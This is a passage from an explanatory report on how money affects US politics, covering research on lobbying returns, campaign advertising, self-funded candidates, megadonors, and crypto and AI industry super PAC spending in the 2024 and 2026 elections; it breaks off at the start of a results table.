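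The betting odds and share prices are observed data, but the 13-point estimate depends on a model of how companies compete, which can be tested on only one bill. Meng lists other common explanations for the bill's failure, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Lobbying could have made passage less likely without being the reason the bill failed.

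### The right committee and the right senator

Earmarks, which are grants that Congress assigns to a named recipient, are easier to study because the law states exactly how much each recipient gets. Universities also make good subjects because most are nonprofits that can't give to candidates through a PAC, so researchers don't have to separate the effects of contributions from those of lobbying.

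De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, found that a university's return on lobbying depended on who represented it in Congress. If its representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, which helps decide how Congress spends money, a 10 percent increase in lobbying brought 2.8 percent more in earmarks. If its senator sat on the equivalent Senate committee, the same increase brought 3.5 percent more. Universities without a member on either committee gained little or nothing from lobbying.

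These percentages also imply diminishing returns. A university with a representative on the House committee would have to increase its lobbying about tenfold to double its earmarks.

The return in dollars is less certain. In a 2002 draft, de Figueiredo and Silverman estimated that each dollar spent on lobbying returned $11 to $17 for universities with a senator on the committee and $20 to $36 for those with a House member. Shortly before the paper was published, Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) reported a return of just over $4.50 for universities with a committee member. Kang argues that even the published method may overstate the return, because it assumes that universities that don't lobby get no earmarks and that universities don't compete for them.

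Committee members favored universities in the areas they represented, even when those universities didn't lobby. After Senator Lauch Faircloth, a committee member, lost his seat to someone who did not join the committee, earmarks for North Carolina's universities fell by half within a year. Lobbying seems to have added to support the universities already had, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help their allies would predict.

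Firms also pay for lobbyists' personal connections to serving legislators. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell immediately by 24 percent when the senator left office, and it did not recover. The loss was larger if the senator had been senior. In a 2010 column on an earlier version of the study, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $177,000 a year per lobbyist.

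The lobbyists lost about a quarter of their revenue when the senator they were connected to left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so the drop is good evidence that clients had been paying for the connection. But the lobbyists kept the rest of their revenue, which suggests that clients mostly valued their expertise or their other contacts. Their fees also don't show what the access achieved.

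Two studies of public companies have used changes in committee membership to estimate how lobbying affects revenue. In *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim (2018) studied cases in which a politician from near a company's headquarters joined a committee that mattered to the company. The appointment gave the company more reason to lobby, but the company had presumably not arranged it. They found that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raised revenue by 3 percent.

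In *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying*, a University of Strasbourg working paper, Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina (2026) studied legislators whose campaigns a company had funded, rather than those who represented the area near its headquarters. When these legislators changed committees, companies tended to keep funding them and began lobbying on the topics they now handled. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raised sales by about 1.1 percent and capital spending by 1.4 percent. They found no such effect on connected companies that didn't lobby, which suggests that a legislator's new committee seat didn't help a company without lobbying.

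Even the smaller estimate implies a very high return. US companies that lobbied in the year to mid-2020 spent an average of about $1.5 million on lobbying and had average sales of about $14.4 billion. For a company with those averages, an extra $150,000 of lobbying would bring in nearly $160 million in additional sales, or more than $50 of profit per dollar of lobbying at a 5 percent profit margin. If most companies could earn that much, they would surely lobby more. The estimates may instead describe companies whose ally has just gained a useful seat, when lobbying is worth more than usual.

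### What investors think lobbying is worth

Lobbying may also protect a firm from policies that the next government might adopt. Buzard, Canen and Saiegh (2025), in *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty*, tested this with stock option prices from before the 2020 presidential election. Options cost more when investors expect a share price to swing widely. An election accounts for more of the expected swings over 30 days than over 60, so comparing 30-day and 60-day options shows how much movement investors expected from the election.

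Across 2,492 listed companies, investors expected smaller share-price swings at those that lobbied, by about 12 to 22 percent of the average, after accounting for differences such as size and industry. For instance, they expected larger swings at the toymaker Mattel, which reported no lobbying, than at its rival Hasbro, which spent $400,000 on it. But lobbying companies were also much larger and older, and statistical adjustments can't rule out that something else made them safer.

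Only 32 percent of the companies lobbied. Buzard and colleagues built a model to explain why. They concluded that the gains are very unequal and shrink quickly as spending rises, while every company has to pay a start-up cost, so lobbying was worthwhile for only about a third of companies. This helps explain Tullock's puzzle, since a company that sees a rival earn a high return may be right to think it would not earn the same.

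Campaign contributions are rare in European Union politics, so the EU is a good place to study whether firms gain from lobbying without them. Wiedemann (2022), in *Firm Lobbying in the European Union*, studied more than 3,600 meetings between firms and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Around the dates of these meetings, the firms' share prices rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percent more than expected. For a company worth €10 billion, that would be a gain of €30 million to €60 million. However, firms can choose when to meet officials and may do so when they already have good news, so Wiedemann does not treat the rise as an effect of the meetings.

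Wiedemann's evidence on grants is better. Firms were more likely to meet commissioners from their own country, and those that did received more money from them. Shared nationality had about ten times as much effect on grants to firms that lobbied as on grants to those that didn't, which suggests this wasn't just favoritism toward firms from home. Wiedemann thinks EU lobbying works mainly by giving officials information, but firms still seem to have gained from supplying it.

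Share prices can also lead researchers to mistake the value of a policy for the value of lobbying for it. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* (2025) found that companies that had lobbied for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, lost 1.68 percent of their share value after Donald Trump, who opposed it, won the 2016 election. But companies lobbied for the agreement because they expected to profit from it, so their shares would probably have fallen even if they had never lobbied.

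### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | Setting | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | Tax saved divided by lobbying | $220 per dollar (22,000%) | Credits lobbying with the whole law |
| Chen and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | Ally's ideology as instrument | $32 per extra dollar (about 3,200%) | Firms got the tax cut even if they didn't lobby |
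| Meng and Rode | 2009–10 climate bill | Betting odds, share prices and a model | Over 400% | One unusual bill |
| Kang | 538 energy policies | Model of competing coalitions | 137–152% | Assumes firms spend the ideal amount |
| De Figueiredo and Silverman | University earmarks | Instruments | 10% more lobbying, 2.8–3.5% more earmarks with a committee member | Ignores competition between universities |
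| Huneeus and Kim | US public companies | Committee changes of nearby politicians | 10% more lobbying, 3% more revenue | Implies very high returns |
| Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina | US public companies | Committee changes of funded legislators | 10% more lobbying, 1.1% more sales | May not apply to firms without such ties |
| Buzard and colleagues | 2020 US election | Option prices | 12–22% less election risk | Firms that lobby differ from others |
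| Wiedemann | EU Commission meetings | Share prices around meetings | 0.3–0.6% rise | Firms choose when to meet |

Only the first four results are rates of return, and they measure different things. The simple division for the tax holiday includes everything the companies gained from the law, while Kang counts only the part of the gain that lobbying made more likely and then subtracts the cost.

Dividing the value of enacted policies by lobbying spending can greatly overstate the return. According to Kang's *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), the policies she studied were worth more than $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying. Suppose the companies had wanted all of these policies and 8 percent of that value had become law, in line with the share of policies that passed. Dividing the resulting $34 billion or so by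 $160 million gives about $210 per dollar spent, almost the same as the well-known figure for the tax holiday. Kang estimates that the oil and gas coalition's return was 152 percent, or about $2.50 back for each dollar spent, which is roughly one-eightieth of that amount.

Kang's figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary lobbying on a bill, though they depend heavily on her model. The 22,000 percent figure shows how much a tax law can be worth to the companies it favors, but it is very weak evidence of what their lobbying achieved. Returns well above 152 percent are plausible for firms with a well-placed ally or an opportunity like the one in 2004.

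### What firms get for their money

Most of the gains in these studies went to particular firms, without changing the main direction of policy. Huneeus and Kim found that companies usually lobby on narrow questions that affect them directly, such as the treatment of a single product, and that the median lobbied bill attracts only two interest groups. This fits the view that money has the most influence when few people are paying attention.

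The tax holiday was much larger, but the trade ruling and the election, not lobbyists, had already made Congress willing to cut corporate taxes. Companies then competed over who would benefit. Multinationals got the holiday, and exporters with few foreign profits got a separate deduction for manufacturing in the United States. The normal tax on foreign profits returned when the holiday ended.

Supporters had promised that the tax holiday would create jobs. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes found in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* that it did not increase companies' investment, employment or research in the United States. For each dollar the companies brought home, they paid out an extra 60 to 92 cents to shareholders, although the rules were meant to prevent this.

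Waxman–Markey is the clearest exception, because it would have changed the direction of US climate policy. If Meng and Rode are right, lobbying made a real difference to the bill's chances, though mainly in favor of the status quo.

Lobbying could also influence policy earlier, by affecting which ideas become bills. Kang warns that her study can't detect this, because she took the list of proposed policies as given. Her results therefore don't mean that Congress would pass roughly the same laws if lobbying were banned.

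## Do rich candidates and very large donors win elections?

Lobbying mostly gets firms narrow benefits from lawmakers whom other people elected. Someone who could decide elections would have far more power over the law. A rich person can try to do this by running for office or by paying for other people's campaigns, but either approach works only if the money changes votes.

### What campaign spending does to votes

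Much of the evidence that campaign spending often doesn't win votes comes from field experiments like Gerber's tests of campaign mail. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

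"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" suggests that party labels are the main reason such contact rarely changes votes. By election day, voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments, so one more leaflet is unlikely to make them abandon their own party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Contact many months before a general election often worked too, but the effect faded before anyone voted. The main exception was a campaign that faced an opponent with unusually unpopular positions and spent heavily on identifying voters who would object to them.

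Opponents' replies can't explain why the experiments found zero effect. To cancel out an effect, an opponent would have to reply only to the voters selected for contact, and it doesn't know who they are. But the experiments measure the effect of one more contact on people who have already heard a lot from both sides, so a campaign that went completely silent might still lose votes. Kalla and Broockman also had less evidence on television and online advertising, and they accept that campaigns can raise turnout.

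Television advertising seems to change a few votes. The New Republic describes a study of advertising from 2000 to 2018 by the political scientists Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a colleague. They compared neighboring counties in the same state but in different television markets. These counties tend to be similar, but their residents see different numbers of political advertisements.

| Office | Gain from 100 more ads than the opponent | Gain from moving from an extreme deficit in ads to an extreme advantage |
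|---|---:|---:|
| President | 0.02 points | 0.5 points |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | 1 point |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | 1.35 points |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | 1.6 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | 1.5 points |

An advertisement for a state treasurer candidate had about 17 times the effect of one for a presidential candidate, probably because voters knew less about the candidates for treasurer. Almost everyone surveyed could rate the presidential candidates, but 20 to 40 percent could not rate candidates for the House or Senate. The advertisements changed people's opinions of the candidates more than they changed who turned out. An extra vote cost about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. At $200 a vote, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race is worth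 about 10,000 votes, which could decide a very close race but not most others.

Even the extreme advantages in the last column are worth less than two points, and campaigns seldom have such an advantage because their opponents usually advertise as much as they do. Danielle Thomsen, a political scientist who studies fundraising, told the Niskanen Center that top fundraisers now raise far more than they used to but are no more likely to win. Campaigns still bought a record amount of advertising in 2026, which Chang, Harland-Dunaway and Intagliata discussed with Sides on election day in *It's been the most expensive election yet* (2026).

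### Why a candidate's own money seems to buy less

Candidates who pay for their own campaigns usually lose, as Steen found in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006). *Where Self-Funders Go Wrong*, in Campaigns & Elections, quotes her saying that candidates' chances of winning tend to fall as they put in more of their own money. The Washington Times (2013) counted 1,752 federal candidates since 1990 who had paid for most of their own campaigns, only 42 of whom had won. NOTUS's *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (2026) reports that a record 69 candidates for Congress spent more than $1 million of their own money in 2026, and that about two-thirds had lost before the general election.

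This is odd if spending wins votes, because a television station charges the same whether the money came from donors or from the candidate. Brown (2009), in *Campaign Spending and Spurious Correlations*, used the difference to test what money does. He separated the two kinds of money in 134 elections for governor from 1998 to 2006. His estimates imply these gains from an extra $10 million in a state of median size:

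| Source of the $10 million | Democratic candidate | Republican candidate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Donors | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| The candidate | 0.8 points | 3.0 points |

The gains from candidates' own money are too small to distinguish from zero. Brown explains that donors avoid candidates who look hopeless, so a large total from donors is a sign that a candidate was already doing well. Rich candidates can put large sums into their own campaigns whether or not they are doing well.

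Weak candidates also have more reason to use their own money. In Brown's data, 30 percent of challengers to a sitting governor put in at least $50,000 of their own money, compared with 10 percent of sitting governors. Among challengers, 39 percent of those with little political experience did so, compared with 13 percent of the experienced ones. The same may be true of self-funders who win. *Are Self-Financed House Members Free Agents?* (2008) found that House members financed themselves because their seats were insecure and they couldn't attract other money.

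Brown concludes that most of the link between spending and votes is spurious. He is probably right that the estimated effect of donors' money is too high, since it includes the effect of the popularity that attracted the donors. But by the same logic, the estimate for personal money may be too low, because the candidates who rely on it tend to be weak. The true effect of a dollar could lie between the two estimates. Brown's results hardly changed when he accounted for political experience, but experience is only part of a candidate's appeal. For Republicans, the gap between the two estimates could also easily be due to chance.

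Fundraising may create support as well as reveal it. In an interview, *The Money Signal* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2026), Thomsen argues that money makes candidates look more electable to party leaders. In most races, a candidate raises either nearly all of the early money or almost none, so an early lead could discourage rivals long before anyone votes. Rich candidates can use their own money to match a rival's total, but this doesn't give them the rival's list of donors.

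Endres points out that researchers know less about why self-funders lose than about how often they lose. Voters may dislike candidates who pay for their own campaigns. If so, a candidate's own money wins fewer votes than donors' money does. Under the other explanations, it could work just as well and still look weaker. Brown's explanation has more evidence behind it, and it accounts for who self-funds as well as who loses.

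### Rich candidates who won and lost

Rick Jackson, a billionaire health care executive, entered Georgia's 2026 race for governor only three and a half months before the Republican primary. He came second with 32.5 percent, 5.9 points behind Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, according to Smart Politics' *Second place primary finishers have won more than half of gubernatorial runoffs*. Because neither won a majority, they went to a runoff, which Jackson won by about six points. Jones had Donald Trump's endorsement and had spent tens of millions of dollars, according to WABE's *Rick Jackson beats Burt Jones, will face Bottoms* (2026). Jackson had spent more than $100 million of his own money. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) called Jackson's win one of the biggest upsets in recent Georgia politics.

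Jackson then committed another $87 million to the general election (Bluestein (2026), in *How Keisha Lance Bottoms overcame the odds to win Georgia's race*). He lost to Bottoms, a Democrat and former mayor of Atlanta, after spending over $200 million in all (Smith (2026), in *Keisha Lance Bottoms set to become first Black woman governor in US*). His record fits Kalla and Broockman's findings. Advertising could introduce a little-known businessman to Republican primary voters, who had to choose among candidates from their own party, but most voters in November could simply follow their party. This is only one case, though, and it was also a very bad year for Republicans.

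Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, spent $216 million of his own money running for governor of California as a Democrat and lost in the primary. The Miami Herald's *Ad nauseam* (2026) reports that he rose in one poll from 1 percent in November to 19 percent shortly before the June vote. The top two candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, and Steyer came third, just over 200,000 votes short in a count of more than 9 million.

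Weigel (2026), in *Why Democrats rejected 'class traitor' Steyer in California*, calls Steyer the least successful self-funding candidate in modern American politics, counting $558 million in spending over this race and his 2020 run for president. That is fair judging by what he won, but his rise in the polls suggests that the money gained him a lot of support. He finished about two points short of a place on the November ballot, and companies including Chevron and Meta had spent tens of millions of dollars against him. But some of his gain may have come from undecided voters making up their minds or from his rival Eric Swalwell leaving the race.

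The reason Steyer stalled is less clear. A media buyer who had worked for him in 2020 told the newspaper that voters who see too many advertisements start to feel that the candidate is trying to buy them. One of his strategists told Weigel that "billionaire" had become Steyer's first name in debates and news stories. But many Democrats were worried that two Republicans would advance, and they moved to Xavier Becerra once polls showed him ahead. That worry would have hurt any Democrat in third place, regardless of wealth.

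Steyer told voters that his wealth meant nobody could buy him. Research on whether self-funded politicians are more independent is mixed. The 2008 article on self-financed House members found that they received half as much interest-group money as their colleagues and argued that this gave them unusual independence. But *Self-Funding of Political Campaigns* found that self-funders' votes responded more to contributions from the interests affected. One possible reason is that many candidates lend their campaigns money rather than give it, and can repay themselves from later donations.

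Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, had more money than his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, early in the race. By July 2026, he and a group supporting him had spent nearly $9 million on advertisements, against Acton's $100,000 (Trau, 2026, *Massive spending gap in Ohio gubernatorial race*). By October, Acton was doing better with donors and Ramaswamy was lending his campaign another $5 million (Evans, 2026, *Ramaswamy Loans Campaign $5 Million More as Acton Outpaces Him With Donors*). An opinion piece, *Ohio handed Vivek Ramaswamy the humiliation he deserved. Good riddance* (2026), put his total loans at more than $41 million. He lost 52 percent to 45. This is the pattern Brown described, in which the candidate with less support from donors makes up the difference himself.

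Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic nomination for president in 2020 and won only American Samoa. But he had won three elections for mayor of New York, a heavily Democratic city, without running as a Democrat. Those wins are some of the better evidence for the power of personal money, although he was the incumbent in two of them. J.B. Pritzker's election as governor of Illinois in 2018 is weaker evidence. The Republican incumbent he beat, Bruce Rauner, was nearly a billionaire himself, so a very rich candidate would have won either way.

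David Trone's campaigns show how much the circumstances of a race matter. Trone, who owns a chain of wine stores, put $12.6 million into his 2022 race for a U.S. House seat in Maryland and won by 9 points, as Roll Call (2022) reported. He was the incumbent, and his opponent had raised little more than $1 million. In 2026, he spent about $25 million trying to return to Congress by challenging a sitting member of his own party, and lost the primary by 7 points.

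### Billionaires in office around the world

These losses contrast with the international record. In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts examined 2,072 people on the *Forbes* list of billionaires and found that 242 (11.7 percent) had sought or held political office. These billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered (80 percent).

The 80 percent figure is much higher than the success rates of American self-funders partly because it counts each election separately, so a billionaire who keeps winning re-election adds a victory every time. In the United States, even ordinary incumbents win nearly all of their races. The American figures also include many people who are merely well off and novices who had little chance of winning. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires win because they can pay for expensive campaigns, often own media companies,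 and can wait for the right race. A candidate who runs only when victory looks likely will usually win, even if the money doesn't help.

In autocracies, 29 percent of billionaires had sought or held office, compared with 5 percent in democracies. The rate was 36.4 percent in China, 21.3 percent in Russia and 3.7 percent in the United States. Those in China who entered politics mostly sat in national assemblies with little power, where a seat brought useful contacts and signaled official approval. In Russia, office could help protect a fortune from the state. Billionaires in democracies need that protection less and can seek influence through donations and lobbying instead, so the low American rate doesn't show that rich Americans have little interest in politics.

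Some billionaires have come close to controlling the law by winning office. Brookings' *Billionaires win when they run for office around the world* describes how Bidzina Ivanishvili, whose fortune equaled a third of the annual output of the country of Georgia, founded a party that won a majority in parliament and made him prime minister. Nobody has a fortune that large relative to the American economy, since even a trillion dollars would be only about 3 percent of annual US output. Ivanishvili's money was also not the only reason he won, because he offered an alternative to a government that some voters already wanted to replace.

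### Megadonors in 2024 and 2026

Very large donors have the same problem as rich candidates, but they can choose whom to support. Elon Musk spent more than $291 million on Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and Trump won. According to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026), many people then took Musk's political power for granted.

Musk spent more in 2026, but the candidates he backed lost almost all the races that mattered to him. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that some counts put his total at $474 million, above the roughly $445 million in filings up to October 14. He gave $216 million to his own super PAC, which worked mainly to get Republicans to vote, and $168 million to the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. More than $200 million went to Texas, where Republicans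 lost both the Senate race and the governorship. Democrats also took six other Senate seats from Republicans.

Musk was the largest of a small group of donors. Twenty people put more than $2 billion into federal races, about a sixth of the projected cost of the whole election, and 100 people supplied 64 percent of outside groups' money. After Musk, Cameron's list of leading donors includes the Republicans Richard Uihlein ($142 million), Jeff Yass ($109 million) and Miriam Adelson ($66 million), and the Democrat Bloomberg ($58 million). Most of the large donors' money favored Republicans, yet Democrats won the House, the Senate and a majority of governorships.

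Bloomberg gave about an eighth as much as Musk and got the House majority he wanted, but Democrats had a strong national swing behind them. Their donors would probably have looked successful whatever they had paid for, and Republican donors unsuccessful, so the result doesn't show that Bloomberg spent his money better.

The swing also makes it hard to tell how much the Republican money helped. Suppose a heavily funded Republican lost by 7 points. The money improved his margin by one point if he would otherwise have lost by 8, but by eight points, a huge effect, if he would otherwise have lost by 15. His defeat shows only that the money didn't make up the whole deficit he would have faced without it.

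The results still show a limit to what money can do. Trump had carried Texas by double digits in 2024, but more than $200 million from Musk did not preserve the Republicans' large advantage there. The results also fit the research on advertising. Even an extreme advantage in advertisements is worth little more than a point in a typical race for governor, and Ramaswamy lost by 7. Those estimates can't be assumed to hold for sums as large as Musk's, though. At $200 a vote, $200 million would yield a million votes, but the study covered far smaller differences in spending, and much of Musk's money paid for turnout work rather than advertisements.

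A better test would be whether Republican support fell less in the races where Musk spent heavily than in similar races where he didn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because donors often give to candidates who are already losing support. The effect of Musk's help in 2024 is similarly uncertain, because Trump might have won without it.

### What donors got besides seats

After the 2024 election, Trump chose several very rich people for unelected posts. He picked Musk and Ramaswamy to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a new body meant to cut federal spending. Good Authority also lists his picks to run NASA and the departments of education and the interior, and to serve as deputy defense secretary and ambassador to the United Kingdom.

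A donor can gain this kind of influence even if his money changed no votes, because the winner only has to believe that it helped or want more of it next time. Backing a candidate who would win anyway can therefore be a sensible way to get a job or a meeting, even though it doesn't change the result. But Trump had other reasons to choose rich allies, including loyalty and shared views, so the appointments don't show what a donation was worth. Musk's position affected many agencies at once, which gave it a wider reach than the clauses and grants that most lobbyists seek.

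The influence lasts only as long as the officeholder wants it to. Musk still had access in October 2026, when Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) reports that the midterm losses had strained their relationship by December. Ramaswamy's appointment by the president did not help him enough to win his election in Ohio.

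## Crypto and AI industry spending in US elections, 2024 to 2026

Megadonors like Musk want many things from government, so it is hard to tell whether they get what they pay for. The crypto industry, which issues and trades digital currencies such as Bitcoin, had fewer goals. It wanted Congress to write rules that suited it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, to stop suing its companies. It also had a lot of money to spend on an issue that few voters followed. Its campaign is the best recent test of whether a rich industry can buy the law it wants.

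### The 2024 campaign

The crypto industry's main super PAC is Fairshake, backed chiefly by the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, spent over $100 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Very little of the advertising was about crypto. Fortune (2024) reported that the industry's super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements in battleground races that did not mention crypto.

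The largest sum, about $40 million, went to Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee and a prominent critic of crypto, was running for re-election against the Republican Bernie Moreno. Fairshake had already spent about $10 million against another critic, Katie Porter, in California's Senate primary. Brown and Porter both lost. The technology writer Molly White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

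Fairshake's spending may not have caused Brown's defeat. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points and Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. At ordinary levels of spending, television advertising seldom shifts a Senate race by more than a point. But other politicians had seen a senator oppose the industry and lose his seat, and they could not know how he would have done without Fairshake.

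### What the industry got

In July 2025, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that the industry had helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers in 2024, who later came together to pass the act. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in February 2025 and abandoned several other crypto cases that year.

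Trump's election is a better explanation than Fairshake's spending on congressional races for why the SEC dropped the cases. He had courted the crypto industry during his campaign and promised to replace the SEC's chair, and the SEC can end a lawsuit without permission from Congress. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, although some of its backers supported Trump separately.

The stablecoin law is harder to attribute. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so they could not pass it alone. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. Trump had little influence over those Democrats, so fear of Fairshake, or hope of its support, could explain some of their votes. But some may have voted for the bill because they thought stablecoins needed rules, and nobody has shown how many would have voted no if Fairshake hadn't existed.

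A second bill, the Clarity Act, offers a rough comparison. It would set rules for most of the rest of the crypto market, including which regulator oversees which tokens. The same Senate considered it under the same president, and Fairshake again had a large fund, but the bill failed a procedural vote on September 15, 2026 (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026). Lang and Price attribute the failure to opposition from Democrats.

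By then, Trump's support may have made Democratic votes harder to win. The industry had grown close to him, and it now expects Democrats to investigate his crypto business dealings. In mid-November, supporters of the bill were still hoping to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that the bill closed a loophole Democrats had objected to (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If it doesn't pass by January, its supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

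The industry got a law that many Democrats were willing to accept but failed to get the broader one that most of them opposed, which suggests it can influence legislation but not control it.

### Brown returns, and Fairshake reports a 92 percent win rate

According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million on the 2026 elections, out of about $260 million available. Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats.

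Brown ran again in Ohio, this time for JD Vance's former seat. The industry spent about $64 million on the race, more than it had ever spent on a single race, with $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown. Brown won, although the industry spent about 50% more than it had in the race he lost. Both results matched the national swing, which favored Republicans in the first election and went against them in the second, and the swing seems to have mattered more than the money both times.

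Fairshake could still point to an impressive record. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. It had claimed 91 percent in 2024. White separated the 2026 races by how close they were expected to be:

| Type of race | Entered | Won | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
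| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

White's total differs slightly from Fairshake's, but both give a win rate of over 90 percent. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have reported winning 80 percent of its races.

Safe seats are a cheap way to raise a win rate because each race counts once, however much a group spends on it. In the general election, crypto super PACs spent $10.4 million on favorites in 31 safe or likely seats, an average of about $335,000 each, and about 190 times that average in Ohio. Their candidates won 31 of these 32 races, but most of the money went to the one who lost, in Ohio. By White's count, about half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to losing campaigns.

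Most of the candidates the industry favored in 2024 were also likely to win. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates that year. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 27 of them had at least a 90 percent chance of winning and 32 were incumbents.

White is a critic of the industry, but her distinction is sound. Her project's *Election results* defines competitive general elections as those rated a toss-up or only leaning toward one side, so the categories don't depend on who won. Her figures show that the win rate is misleading, but not that the money was useless. The three Fairshake-backed candidates who lost competitive general elections were all Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. A gift to a safe incumbent may also still buy access.

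Fairshake did better in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. They spent nearly $8 million helping Andy Barr win the Republican Senate primary in Kentucky, and he later won the seat. They also spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois, but she won both the primary and the general election.

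Fairshake publicly emphasized Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Senator Pete Ricketts. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said the group was proud to have helped Ricketts, who had voted for the Clarity Act. Ricketts won by 6.6 points, so he might have won without Fairshake's spending. Osborn had also spoken positively of crypto, so the industry was protecting an ally on the Senate Banking Committee rather than trying to defeat a critic of crypto.

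### The AI industry copies the model

Fairshake's apparent success in 2024 attracted imitators. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws.

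Public First Action, a rival nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs, wants stronger safeguards. It received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its donations from being used on elections, though a restricted gift can free other money for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs. The two sides are closer than their advertising suggests. Both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

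This was the money of AI firms, their owners and their employees, not AI-held wealth.

The two networks fought hardest over the House seat for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator running in the June Democratic primary, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million to support him and that all groups favoring AI safety spent a total of about $19 million.

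Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but this did little for Leading the Future's cause because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The result also doesn't show that the attack worked, since Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg.

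The attack may have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, notes that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credits the backlash for bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. But about twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him, which could explain his rise just as well.

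After New York, both networks were more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Voters had become hostile to the industry, and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites polling in which seven in ten Americans opposed data center construction. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future avoided discussing its own industry. In a Texas primary, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, the eventual nominee, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

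The November results, from Sataua and White, were poor for both networks:

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
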